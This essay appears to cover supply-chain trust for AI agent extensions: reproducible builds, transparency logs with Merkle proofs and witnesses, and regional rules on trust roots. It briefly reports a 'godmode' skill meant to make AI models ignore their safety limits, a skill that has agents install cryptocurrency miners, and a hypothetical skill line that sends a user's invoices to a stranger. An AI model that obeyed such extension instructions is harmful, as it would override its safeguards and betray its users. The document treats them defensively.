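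A user can't verify a remote MCP server by rebuilding its package, because the operator can publish the source, an attestation and a reproducible package, then run a different program. Some processors can sign a statement of which program they have loaded, and a user could compare that with a reproducible build. The operator would have to use such hardware and make the statements available, and the statements wouldn't cover other services to which the server sends data. If the source is public, running the server locally is more practical.

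### What lies outside the package

Like a pin, a rebuild covers only the skill's own folder, not the software and services its instructions tell the agent to use. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, measured these dependencies in 1,434,046 skills downloaded through the SkillsMP catalogue in June 2026. Their program looked for evidence in the headers, prose and scripts, since skills have no standard way to declare dependencies. On a human-labelled test set, 92% of the dependencies it reported were correct, and it found 98% of those present.

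| Type of direct dependency | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Another skill | 8.92% |
| A software package | 15.48% |
| An outside service, such as an MCP server | 22.25% |
| At least one of these | 36.60% |

Only 1.40% of skills had a header field that looked like a declaration of dependencies. Across all the skills, about 72% of the npm packages and 73% of the PyPI packages came only through other skills. For example, windows-95-web-designer named three other skills and no packages, but those skills led to 1,754 packages. The counts include optional dependencies, so an agent wouldn't necessarily install all of them.

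Someone who verified only the windows-95-web-designer folder would not have checked any of those packages. Names are unreliable for finding the missing dependencies, because 58.73% of skills shared a name with at least one other skill, usually with different contents. Only 20.12% of skills had a version number. A skill's author therefore needs to list each dependency's source and exact commit or hash, and anyone rebuilding the skill has to check each dependency separately.

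### The cost for small authors

Attestations add little work for authors who already release through GitHub. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), by a company that helped build PyPI's system, says that most users of trusted publishing won't have to change anything, because the standard upload tool creates attestations automatically. An author who builds on a laptop or uses an unsupported service has to move the release process first. That is more work for a volunteer who publishes one skill, and it makes the author dependent on a company whose service may be hard to reach from some countries.

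A reproducible build takes more work, since the author has to pin tools and remove causes of variation, but other people can do much of the checking. Dietrich and White ran both of their rebuilding tools on one ordinary computer in about 24 days, or less than two minutes per attempt. Explaining a mismatch takes people's time. In Solarin and colleagues' study, the researchers needed 30 to 60 minutes per package to do it by hand.

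A registry could reduce the work by building packages itself, as Debian and F-Droid do, or by recording the tools and commands used to build each upload. It shouldn't reject unattested extensions while so few authors can supply attestations, but it could show which extensions rebuilders have matched to their source. Some Android clients do this for IzzyOnDroid, an app repository where about two-thirds of apps have reproducible builds. One client can be set to use only those apps.

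### Malicious source reproduces perfectly

If a thief adds a password stealer to Lena's public repository, every honest rebuilder will reproduce the malicious package exactly. The cloned Paperclip skills would also have passed a rebuild check, because the attacker published the malicious text in a public repository. An attestation for them would have been accurate, but it would have protected only users who noticed that it named the wrong GitHub organisation.

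The objection is right about what a match proves, but many attacks avoid the public source. Solarin and colleagues point to recent npm and PyPI attacks in which the published package differed from the source that people had reviewed. In March 2026, for example, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library. When users insist on a match, an attacker has to put the malicious code in the repository, where Git keeps a history of the change and reviewers can find it, but only if they read the source.

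Reproducible builds therefore help most with a compiled MCP server, whose users can't easily read what they install. With a text-only skill, the user already has the source. A match shows that the mirror's SKILL.md is the same as the one in Lena's repository, but a pinned commit would show that too. Someone still has to read the instructions.

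## Transparency logs: showing every user the same release

Suppose someone pressures Lena into making a version 1.7 of invoice-sorter just for Tom, with an extra line that sends his invoices to a stranger. She builds it from a side branch and signs it, and Tom's mirror gives it to him while everyone else gets the ordinary 1.7. The signature is valid, and an attestation and a rebuild from that branch would pass too. Tom could discover the attack by comparing his copy with someone else's, but he has no reason to try. The same attack could target a whole country that depends on one mirror.

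A transparency log spares Tom this comparison. It is a public list of releases and their hashes. The operator can add entries but can't change or remove any without detection. Tom's client refuses every release whose hash isn't on the list. If Lena leaves the special version off, Tom's client won't install it. If she adds it, anyone who reads the list can see two different hashes for version 1.7. She could number it 1.7.1 instead, but then other users would see a release on the list that they never received. *Contour* (2017), a design for logging Debian's packages, treats such a mismatch as a warning sign.

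Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and says a log adds a "certificate of intent". If a thief signs a release with Lena's key and has to log it, Lena can find an entry she didn't make. This works only if clients refuse unlogged releases and people read the log.

### A Merkle tree over eight releases

Logs usually arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree so that clients don't have to download the whole list to check one release. The tree combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. In this diagram, a to h are the hashes of eight log entries, ab is the hash of a and b joined together, and so on up to the root.

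```
                abcdefgh
              /          \
          abcd            efgh
         /    \          /    \
       ab      cd      ef      gh
      /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
     a    b  c    d  e    f  g    h
```

Suppose the ordinary invoice-sorter 1.7 is the sixth entry. Tom's client computes the hash f from the files it received, plus the release's name and version. The log supplies three other hashes: e, gh and abcd.

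1. The client hashes e and f together to get ef.
2. It hashes ef and gh together to get efgh.
3. It hashes abcd and efgh together to get the root.

If the result equals the root that the log's operator signed, the entry is in the log. The special version would give a different f, and nobody knows a practical way to find three hashes that lead from that f to the same root.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so a log with n entries needs log<sub>2</sub>(n) hashes, rounded up. Doubling the log adds one hash. If a log had one entry for each of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June, a proof would need at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes with SHA-256. The first log of Google's own Android apps had 1,797,152 entries when the company archived it, so a proof takes 21 hashes.

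A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose Tom's client last saw the log on Monday, when it had six entries and its root was the hash of abcd and ef. By Wednesday it has eight entries. The log now supplies abcd, ef and gh. The client hashes abcd with ef and checks that it gets Monday's root. It then hashes ef with gh, hashes abcd with the result, and checks that it gets Wednesday's root. If the operator had changed the third entry since Monday, abcd would be different, and the operator could not supply three hashes that produce both roots.

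The operator signs each new root together with the number of entries, creating a signed snapshot called a checkpoint. Valsorda explains in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that the checkpoint and an entry's proof fit in one small file, which a client can check with the log's public key without contacting the log. A mirror can therefore distribute the file alongside the release, as it would a signature.

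### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest log operator could show Tom one tree and everyone else another, which is called a split view. Tom's tree has the special 1.7 as its sixth entry, and the other tree has the ordinary 1.7. Each tree has a signed root and valid proofs, so Tom's client accepts the special version while Lena's other users see nothing wrong. *Gyokuro* (2026) describes the same attack on website certificate logs, where the operator shows one log to browsers and another to the people who look for bad certificates.

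The operator has to keep up the deception forever, because Tom's client remembers the last root it saw and no proof can connect that root to the public tree. Cox and Valsorda (2019) point out in *Proposal*, their design for Go's checksum database, that the server must always give the victim the false log and never give it to anyone else. If the server makes one mistake, the client stops with an error, and the two signed roots prove that the operator cheated.

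An operator may be able to recognise its victims by their requests, though. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) notes that an ordinary client requests a proof for one entry, while a monitor downloads every entry. Many newer logs publish their hashes in fixed blocks called tiles. A client downloads complete tiles and works out the proof itself, so its requests reveal less about it.

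Users can also expose a split view by comparing roots with one another, a practice called gossip. But *Fortress* (2026) observes that gossip and shared bulletin boards are resource-intensive and not always available, and proposes using people's social connections instead. Many logs rely on witnesses, independent parties that each remember the last checkpoint they saw. Before signing a new checkpoint, a witness asks for proof that it extends the old one. Tom's client accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

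The number of signatures a client should require depends on how many witnesses might cheat. Suppose the client trusts a list of five witnesses and requires three signatures. If one witness is dishonest and signs both trees, the operator can show one tree to two of the honest witnesses and the other tree to the remaining two, so each tree gets three signatures. If the client requires four signatures, three witnesses have to cheat. In general, a split view needs at least 2N − M dishonest witnesses when the client requires N signatures from a list of M. However, requiring four of five signatures also means that installations stop when two witnesses are offline.

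The threat model of Sigsum, a log for signed checksums, assumes an attacker who controls the signer's key, the download server, the log and a few of the witnesses. Sigsum's only defence against such an attacker is detection. Transparency.dev, a project that develops logging tools, points out that witnesses don't look at what the entries contain. If Lena's special version is in the one log that everyone sees, every witness will sign the checkpoint. A monitor, someone who reads the entries, has to find the special version.

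### Three working systems

Packages in Go, Google's programming language, are called modules. The Go project, Sigstore and Google's Android division all run transparency logs, but they log different things.

| Log | What an entry records | Who checks an installation | How mirrors fit in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go checksum database | Module name, version and hashes | The go command, by default | Any mirror can supply the files and pass on the log's data |
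| Rekor | A signature, the hash it covers and who signed | Clients that verify Sigstore signatures | A mirror can distribute the proof with the package |
| Google apps on Android | Hash of the app file, package name and version | Anyone who runs Google's checking tool | A user can check a copy from any store |
| Pixel system software | Identifier of the system version and a hash of its images | The phone's owner, from a computer | The check covers what is on the phone, wherever it came from |

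Go's database comes closest to solving the problem of unofficial mirrors. Its designers call a download correct if it is "the same code everyone else downloads". Module authors don't need keys. When the go command installs a module that isn't yet in the project's lockfile, it gets the hash and a proof from the database and checks the files against the hash. If nobody has requested that version before, the database fetches it, records its hash and returns the hash. Neither a mirror nor the author can later substitute other code under the same version number without causing an error. If the command can't get a hash from the database, the installation fails, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the check by blocking the connection.

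The Go Blog says Go's checksum database lets people safely use an "otherwise untrusted proxy" ("proxy" is Go's term for a mirror). The mirror can even safely relay the database's replies, because it can't forge the signature on them. Go's source code also has a built-in setting for a second database address that is reachable from mainland China.

A flaw in this protection became public on 7 May 2026, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-42501* (2026). A mirror that passed on the database's replies could send an empty reply, or one about a different module, and the go command would treat the download as verified. According to Go's report, a malicious mirror could use this to supply altered modules or an altered Go toolchain, which the go command would download and run. The log and its signatures worked as designed, but the go command, like the client in Plugin4Shell, left out a check. It did not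 confirm that the reply contained the hash it had asked for. Versions 1.25.10 and 1.26.3 fix the flaw, but a wrong hash could still be in a project's lockfile, so users of untrusted mirrors also have to delete the lockfile and verify everything again.

Rekor, the log in which Sigstore records signatures, has no central list of which hash belongs to which version. To find a special version of invoice-sorter, a monitor would look for signatures by Lena's account or repository and compare them with the releases in the registry. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* describes a redesigned log with tiles and built-in support for witnesses. The new log is in production, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that uses it by default. But Sigstore has dropped its plan to make version 2 the default for its public service. Version 2 breaks some older clients, and the coming switch to quantum-resistant cryptography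 will break clients again, so the project may try to disrupt users only once.

Google's app log covers the company's production apps released after 1 May 2026, plus the parts of Android that it updates separately. Someone who gets a copy of such an app from a regional store can look up its hash in the log. If a copy with Google's signature isn't there, Google didn't intend to release it. The log doesn't cover other companies' apps, so it couldn't have helped with the copies of WeChat on Mumayi. The check described in Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* also requires connecting the phone to a computer, installing developer tools and running several commands, so an attacker who targets one ordinary user can expect that user never to do it.

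Witness systems are still being developed. Google plans to connect its app log to a public network of witnesses and meanwhile invites outsiders to check the log's integrity. Transparency.dev lists Google's own witnesses as test systems, with a production version in preparation.

### Whether anyone reads the logs

The best evidence that outsiders check a software log comes from Go. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes Source Spotter, an auditor that a developer outside Google has run since 2020. It checks that Go's database is consistent and doesn't list two hashes for the same version of a module. It also rebuilds each new Go toolchain from source and compares the hash with the one in the log. By October 2025, it had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains since Go 1.21.0. A separate service, GopherWatch, notifies subscribers when a new version of a module appears.

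Sigstore's users seem to pay less attention. For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), Kalu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners about their signing tools. Eight used Rekor, three of them in pilot projects, and several named the log as an advantage of Sigstore. But participants said very little about monitoring or witnesses, and the only one who brought up monitoring complained about the effort. Others may monitor the log without having mentioned it. Still, ordinary developers probably monitor even less than this sample, because the researchers recruited most participants through contacts in this field.

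The tools for reading Rekor were also immature at the time. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (December 2025) described work to make rekor-monitor ready for production. A package's maintainer can run it from a GitHub repository and get an alert when someone signs with the project's identity. Trail of Bits listed a hosted alert service as a next step, so maintainers still had to set up their own monitor.

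Website certificates have had public logs for much longer, and a bad entry can still go unnoticed. From February 2024 to August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. Fina says they were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs a monitor that alerts its customers to unauthorized certificates, but it learned of these from outsiders in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons: its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, there were too many alerts to review by hand, and so the company hadn't turned them on for all its domains.

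Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, because most DNS programs accept certificates that aren't in any log. They would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina hadn't logged them. Cloudflare has since reduced some of the noise by no longer alerting customers about certificates it issued for them itself, according to its *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*.

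Running a monitor takes a computer that is always on and a copy of the log, so most people would leave it to a service. They then have to trust the service to report everything. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) proposes an addition to certificate logs that would let subscribers verify that their notifications are correct.

### A log for agent extensions

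A log for extensions could copy most of Go's design. Valsorda considers the entry format the most important decision because it determines what monitors can find. An entry could look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name | io.github.lena/invoice-sorter | Lena can find every entry under her name |
| Version | 1.7 | The log accepts only one hash for each name and version |
| Folder hash | SHA-256 hash of the sorted list of files and their hashes | Covers SKILL.md, the scripts and everything else |
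| Signer | Lena's GitHub account, with its permanent number | A new owner of the account name looks different |
| Type | Release or withdrawal | A withdrawal refers to an earlier release |
| Reason | A code for malware, security flaw or author's choice | Clients can respond differently to each |

The entry contains a hash of the instructions instead of the text because the operator can never delete an entry. If the log stored the text, someone could publish a skill containing illegal material or another person's private data, and it would stay there permanently. Mistakes are permanent too. Go's database still lists a toolchain called 1.9.2rc2, which the Go team released by accident and which has an invalid version number.

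For the same reason, Lena can't withdraw 1.7 by removing its entry and has to add a withdrawal notice instead. The log should accept a notice only from the release's signer or the registry, or anyone could withdraw a competitor's skill. Clients must then find the notice, but a Merkle proof can only show that the release is in the log, not that no withdrawal follows it. The operator should therefore also publish a short signed list of all withdrawn releases, with an expiry date. Monitors can rebuild the list from the log, so they can prove it if the operator leaves out a notice.

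During installation, the client would compute the folder hash, check the proof and the witnesses' signatures, and confirm that the release is not on the withdrawal list. It would refuse the extension if any step failed, including when the server sent an empty reply.

Suppose a stale mirror offers version 1.6, which Lena has withdrawn, with the proof from its release day. According to pkg.go.dev, the documentation site for Go packages, witnesses re-sign only the latest tree they have seen, so the time on their signatures shows whether a checkpoint is fresh. Tom's client can reject any checkpoint more than a day old. But the mirror could then attach a fresh proof for 1.6, which would be valid because 1.6 will always be in the log. Only the withdrawal list would stop that installation. Go does not block withdrawn versions this way. An author can mark a version as retracted by publishing a newer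 one, but according to Google (2023), Go's official mirror keeps supplying openly licensed modules even after their authors delete them.

A store's Chinese translation of invoice-sorter has a different folder hash from the original, so the client refuses it. Cox and Valsorda accept the same result for Go, because a client can't tell a mirror that modifies modules from an attacker. The store can log the translation as a release under its own name and attach the signed statement that links it to Lena's original. All the store's users would then get the same translation, and Lena could find it if the log entry included the original's name.

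If Mei carries the skill and its proof to an offline computer on a USB stick, her client can check them there. But it can't learn about later withdrawals, and the checkpoint gets older every day. Three of the practitioners Kalu and colleagues interviewed named offline use as a difficulty with Rekor. Mei could bring a new checkpoint and withdrawal list once a week and set her client to accept ones up to eight days old. She might still install something up to eight days after its author has withdrawn it.

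For a remote MCP server, the log can record the server's address and a hash of its tool list. If the list is supposed to be the same for all users, a user's client can check that it received the same tool descriptions as everyone else's. The server can still respond differently to different users when they call a tool, and the log would not show this.

### Extension logs in 2026

No skill registry or plugin marketplace appears to run such a log. The nearest attempt is OpenScribbler's *MOAT*, a draft protocol in which registries sign collections of skills, MCP settings and other agent content, and record their identity in a transparency log. The specification is at version 0.7.1, and the first programs that use it are still in development. In March, Bhardwaj listed a log of skill publications as future work. Hood's *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (2026) proposes a log that would record agents'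 identities and operations, but not the extensions they install.

Some extensions are already in transparency logs because of how their authors distribute them. An MCP server published as a Go module is in Go's checksum database, and the go command checks it even when it comes from a mirror. Rekor contains attestations for servers on npm and PyPI, and signatures for skills and plugins that their authors sign through Sigstore's public service. ClawHub's skills have no comparable protection unless their authors arrange it themselves.

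### Detection comes after the release

A log doesn't stop anyone from publishing malware, and Tom's invoices may be gone by the time somebody notices the special 1.7. Google argues that the risk of discovery deters attackers. This is plausible for a company or registry with a reputation to lose, but less so for a thief who needs only one successful installation and doesn't mind if Lena finds out the next morning.

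A waiting period would make detection more useful. Tom's client could require proof that the release was in a checkpoint that witnesses signed at least 24 hours ago. Monitors would then have a day to object before he could install it.

The alerts also have to reach the right people. Rekor-monitor warns the owner of an identity about unexpected signatures, which helps if a thief is using that identity. If Lena made the special version under pressure, she already knows about the entry and may not be free to speak. Someone else then has to examine the release, and they need its files because the log contains only a hash. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017), a design for the Linux installer APT, guarantees that auditors can get the source code for every installed program. An extension log could likewise require registries to make every logged release available to monitors,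 who would treat a hash without files as a warning.

Identical files can also behave differently for different users. Lena's ordinary 1.7 could contain an instruction that applies only if the user's invoices are in Czech. Every user would receive that instruction and the log would be consistent, but the attacker would at least have had to make it public.

### What lookups reveal

A client that queries the log for every extension reveals to the log's operator what its user installs and when. That may be sensitive for a lawyer who installs a skill for asylum applications. Go reduces the problem by querying the log only for new or updated modules and caching the results. Users can also send their requests through a mirror so that the log's operator sees only the mirror, but the mirror's operator already knows what they download.

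If the proof comes with the extension, the client doesn't have to query the log. Alternatively, the client can download the whole log. Cox and Valsorda estimated about 200 bytes per entry, or 20 GB for 100 million entries. At that size, a log with ten releases for each of ClawHub's 65,175 skills would take about 130 MB, which a company or regional store could easily copy and keep up to date for its users.

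The entries themselves can give away secrets too. Several of the practitioners worried that a public log would expose details of their companies' internal software. A skill called merger-plan-acme would reveal something by its name alone, even if the log contained only a hash of its files. Companies therefore have to keep internal skills out of the public log, and their clients need a list of names never to look up. Go handles this with a setting for private modules. If a developer forgets to use it, the installation fails, but only after the go command has sent the name.

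## Trust across jurisdictions

Pins, signatures and logs all rely on a hash or key that someone supplies, and a government can give orders to whoever supplies it. Suppose Lena lives in Germany, an American company runs the registry that publishes the invoice-sorter skill, and Mei, in Chengdu, gets the skill from a mirror in Shenzhen. A German court could order Lena to withdraw the skill. American law could forbid the registry from serving certain people. Chinese regulators could block the registry's address or make the mirror delete the skill.

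Mei's client needs a root of trust, and every candidate is subject to one of these governments. Lena can sign her own skill, but Mei has to get Lena's key from somewhere other than the mirror. The registry can vouch for thousands of authors, as long as Mei's client can get the registry's keys. A Chinese store is easier for Mei to reach and hold to account, but it has to obey Chinese government orders. In practice, the client's maker chooses the root of trust, because the client ships with the first keys.

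Governments may distrust the client as well. In July 2026, a threat-sharing platform run by China's industry ministry warned that some versions of Claude Code could detect Chinese users and send their region and proxy details to a remote server. The platform advised users to avoid versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, according to 动静新闻's *工信部发布提示：美国AI编程工具Claude Code存在安全风险隐患* (2026). But the fix for Plugin4Shell first appeared in 2.1.179, so someone who followed the warning by going back to 2.1.90 would lose it. Only versions after 2.1.196 both include the fix and fall outside the warning.

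### What users in mainland China can reach

China doesn't publish a list of the foreign services it blocks, and access varies between networks and from week to week. The general pattern is as follows.

| Service | Access from mainland China | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Usually reachable, often slow, with interruptions | Copies on Chinese code hosts |
| npm | Usually reachable, can be slow | Alibaba's mirror and others |
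| PyPI | Usually reachable, can be slow | University and company mirrors |
| ClawHub | Slow and unstable in spring 2026; unclear since | The official China mirror or SkillHub |
| Sigstore | Unclear | None known |

GitHub is a special case because Chinese companies depend on it. China blocked it for a few days in January 2013 and restored access after developers complained. GitHub serves individual files from separate addresses, and some of these have been less reliable than the main site, so a user may be able to read a skill's page but not install the skill.

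Sigstore's public services may not work reliably from mainland China, because they run on Google's cloud and China blocks many Google services. Authors can sign with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, but Google accounts are hard to use there without a VPN. A Chinese author would probably have to use one of the other two.

### Checking a file without reaching the service

Mei can check a signature offline because a mirror can pass on Sigstore's bundle, but her client needs current keys. According to Sigstore's *Configuring Cosign with Custom Components*, the signing tool Cosign starts with a built-in root and then fetches newer keys from Sigstore's update repository.

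Suppose Mei installed her client in January, Sigstore changed its log key in June, and Lena signed a release in July. If the client can't fetch the new key, it will reject Lena's release even though it is genuine. A mirror can solve this by also passing on the update files. The update repository uses TUF, so the mirror can't substitute its own keys. It can only withhold the files until the client's copy expires.

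| What the client needs | Can an untrusted mirror supply it? |
|---|---|
| The skill, its signature and its log proof | Yes |
| The first root keys | No, they must come from elsewhere |
| Later root keys | Yes, if the earlier ones have signed them |
| A current log checkpoint and withdrawal list | Yes, but it has to fetch them again every day or so |

Signing a new release through a mirror is harder than checking one, because signing needs a live login, a certificate and a log entry. If Sigstore is unreachable from China, Chinese users could still check skills from Germany, but Chinese authors would struggle to sign their own. They could use long-lived keys instead, but would then have to distribute those keys and protect them from theft.

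Mei's client also needs a rule for checks it can't complete. Installing the skill anyway would reward anyone who blocks the verification service, but if the client always refuses, users will look for a way to disable the check, and a setup guide on the mirror may well explain how. The guide might even have them replace the built-in root with the mirror's own, after which every check would pass. A better client would accept a valid proof for a limited time and show Mei what it has and hasn't confirmed, for example that Lena signed these files but that it last retrieved the withdrawal list nine days ago.

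### Chinese rules

A website on a mainland Chinese server needs a filing with the authorities even if it makes no money, so a free skill mirror hosted in Shenzhen needs one. Under the industry ministry's 2023 rules, anyone who offers an internet information service through an app in China must file the app, and stores may not distribute apps that lack a filing. Rules from 2022 also require app stores to file with the internet regulator, check developers' identities and review apps.

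The 2022 rules define an app as software that runs on a mobile device and provides information services to users. A skill for an agent on a laptop doesn't fit that definition. A skill for a phone's built-in agent is harder to classify because it adds a service to a mobile device without being an app. A free mirror of skills therefore needs a website filing but probably not an app filing for each skill.

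The industry ministry addressed agents on phones more directly in a notice of 6 November 2026, which covers phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent. According to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), the notice calls for risk assessments, a better system for managing how agents reach users, and declarations by app developers on whether agents may operate their apps. Device makers must have experts assess their plans before updating agents already in use. The rules concern agents and the devices they come with, so they would probably affect an independent mirror of skills only if a phone maker used it as a source.

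China's commercial cryptography regulations, revised in 2023, affect operators of roots of trust more than they affect mirrors. They require certification or security assessments for certain products and systems that affect national security or the public interest. They don't generally stop an ordinary user from checking a signature made with a foreign algorithm, so a free mirror can probably pass on Lena's signature unchanged. A Chinese service that issued signing certificates to the public, as Sigstore's Fulcio does, might need a licence. Some government customers may also require a signature made with SM2, China's own signature algorithm, which a store could add without changing Lena's.

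The official notices on OpenClaw are mostly advice. In March 2026, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published six things to do and six to avoid. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) mentions official updates, minimal permissions and strict limits on internet exposure. The fuller text in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”* warns that plugins and skill packages could bring supply-chain attacks into offices. It recommends separate networks, complete logs and a ban on unapproved OpenClaw agents inside a company's network.

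Later that month, China's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, and an industry association released guidelines for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers, as Cui (2026) reports in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* cites a Bloomberg report that the central government had warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

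CNCERT's June notice, *国家互联网应急中心预警：部分智能体Skills存在“越狱”攻击与恶意挖矿风险*, deals with skills themselves. Its two main examples are godmode, which tries to make AI models ignore their safety limits, and Bonero-Miner, which has agents download a program to mine a cryptocurrency that hides who paid whom. The centre advised individuals to get skills from "official channels" and companies to keep a list of approved skills. Chang (2026), in *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*, describes the target as a grey market for unregulated extensions.

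CNCERT doesn't define an official channel. Huawei's Kunpeng guidance accepts only ClawHub's main site. But CNCERT thanked Tencent, which runs SkillHub, and Volcengine, which supports the official China mirror, for technical help, so it presumably didn't mean to warn people away from both. CNCERT's notice puts no direct duty on a free mirror, but a company that follows it won't install a skill from a mirror until someone has approved it.

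### European and American rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected hardware supplied commercially on the European market. It came into force in December 2024 but applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties, including those of importers and distributors, start on 11 December 2027.

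An importer will have to confirm that a manufacturer outside the EU has assessed the product, prepared the documents and added the CE mark. A distributor has fewer checks to make. Both must stop supplying a product they have reason to believe breaks the rules, and tell the manufacturer about vulnerabilities they learn of. Someone who sells a product under their own name, or changes it substantially and then supplies it commercially, takes on the manufacturer's duties. A paid European store that rewrote invoice-sorter to file tax returns could take on those duties.

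The Act also creates a category with lighter obligations for open-source software stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with authorities, but don't face the Act's fines. Copying files to a server doesn't make someone a steward, because it isn't sustained support for a product's development.

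A free, non-commercial mirror of skills is therefore largely outside the Act. According to the Act's recitals, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself put the software on the market. But a free mirror can still count as commercial if a company runs it to sell cloud services or collect data. It is also unclear whether the Act covers text-only skills, because it defines software as computer code, and SKILL.md is prose that an agent carries out as if it were code.

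American sanctions depend more on who is involved than on whether anyone pays. They bind American companies and citizens, and can reach foreigners whose transactions pass through the United States. In 2019, GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other places under sanctions, though it kept many public repositories available. In January 2021, it obtained a licence to restore full service to Iranian developers. A free mirror run by an American could face the same limits. One run by a German volunteer mostly would not if it had no American connection, but its hosting company might be American.

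American export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download for free, with some exceptions for encryption, so most of ClawHub's public skills should fall outside them. China isn't under a general embargo, so neither export rules nor sanctions stop an ordinary Chinese mirror from copying ordinary public skills. The risk comes from people and organisations on sanctions lists, and from code hosts that restrict more than the law requires because they can't easily tell who their users are.

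### Google's Android developer verification

Google is now trying to give nearly all Android phones outside China one authority on who released an app. Until now, a phone could not check on first installation whether a certificate with the name "Lena" on it was hers. According to Google's *Android developer verification*, developers must prove their identity and register each app's package name. They prove control of an app by supplying a copy signed with their private key. Google then has a record linking a person, a package name and one or more keys.

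This would have helped Mei with the repackaged Android version of invoice-sorter if her phone was covered and Lena had registered. The repackager used Lena's package name with his own key, which would not match Google's record. He could register a new package name, but he would have to supply an identity. Google doesn't examine what the app does in this process, so a verified developer can still publish malware. After Google removes it, the same person should find it harder to return under another name.

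*Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. They first applied to the stores of Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, vivo, Honor and Transsion. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will extend them to every country from January 2027, and to every source of apps over the following months. Google says that registered apps make up over 99% of Android installations.

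Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without showing identity documents. Full accounts outside Google Play cost $25. Users can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls an advanced flow. They turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone, wait a day and then confirm with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Google's *Frequently asked questions* explains the delay as a defence against scammers who pressure victims over the phone. Developers can also install apps from a computer without waiting.

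The check applies only to phones that Google has certified. It reaches them through Google Play services, background programs that phones without Google's software lack. Bayton's *Certifying Android devices* (2024) notes that Google offers no certification for China, so manufacturers there use the open-source version of Android. F-Droid counts more than 95% of Android devices outside China as certified, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

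The rules don't cover most of the stores where Wang and colleagues found so many altered copies, because those stores served phones in China. Registered package names are meant to stop same-name clones like the ones they found. Xiaomi, Oppo, vivo and Honor take part in Google's programme with their stores abroad, but their phones in China follow other rules.

Sanctions create another gap, because Google exempts developers in sanctioned countries from verification. Google says these developers can keep distributing apps, but that users in those countries won't get the added protection. It is unclear how the exemption will work for developers there whose users live elsewhere.

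F-Droid objects mainly because it signs many of the apps it builds with its own keys, often under the original package names. It says it can't make independent developers register with Google, and that if it registered their package names itself, it would "effectively seize exclusive distribution rights". According to heise's *F-Droid*, the project expects the policy to end F-Droid in its present form.

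A post in the F-Droid forum thread *Google will require developer verification to install Android apps, including sideloading* reports that phones still blocked F-Droid's signed copy of App Manager after the developer registered the app. Registration should have removed the block on his own build in several countries. Google lets a developer register several keys for one app and has published a guide for open-source stores, so the problem can be fixed if each developer acts and F-Droid cooperates. Reproducible builds are another solution. When F-Droid's build matches the developer's, F-Droid can distribute the file with the developer's own signature, and one registration covers both.

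Other critics worry about the power this gives Google. In Keep Android Open's letter *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026), F-Droid and dozens of other organisations argue that Google could disable any app across the Android ecosystem. They also object to a worldwide database of developers that governments could demand to see. EFF, an American digital rights group that signed the letter, points to ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers. Apple removed it at least partly because of threats from the US government, and Google soon removed similar apps from its own store. Registration would let Google apply such a decision to apps from other sources too.

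The advanced flow only partly resolves this objection. A determined user could still install a banned app after a day, but most people will never go through five steps for an app they have only heard about. The 99% figure doesn't resolve it, because an app for dissidents or asylum lawyers may account for very few installations.

### Three ways to arrange the root of trust

Agent extensions could use one global root that every client accepts, as Android does outside China. Each country could instead run its own root. Petrov (2026) shows that there are few technical obstacles to this by describing a ready-made service for running a TUF repository, with one address for clients and another for the administrators who set it up and sign its root. Organisations in several countries could also share control of a root.

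Shared control could begin with threshold keys. Suppose seven people each hold a root key, and any change to the trusted keys needs five signatures. A government would need five signatures to install its own key, but it could block every change by stopping three people, since the remaining four couldn't reach the threshold. In general, with n holders and a threshold of k, forging a change takes k holders and blocking one takes n − k + 1, so raising the threshold makes forgery harder but blocking easier.

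If no country has more than two of the seven holders, no single government can block or forge a change. Two governments acting together could control four holders, enough to block a change but not to forge one. The location of the equipment matters too. The keys at the top of the internet's domain name system have had holders from many countries since 2010, but both original sites for using them were in the United States. Sigstore's five key holders come from different companies and universities, which protects against a bad employer but not necessarily against a government.

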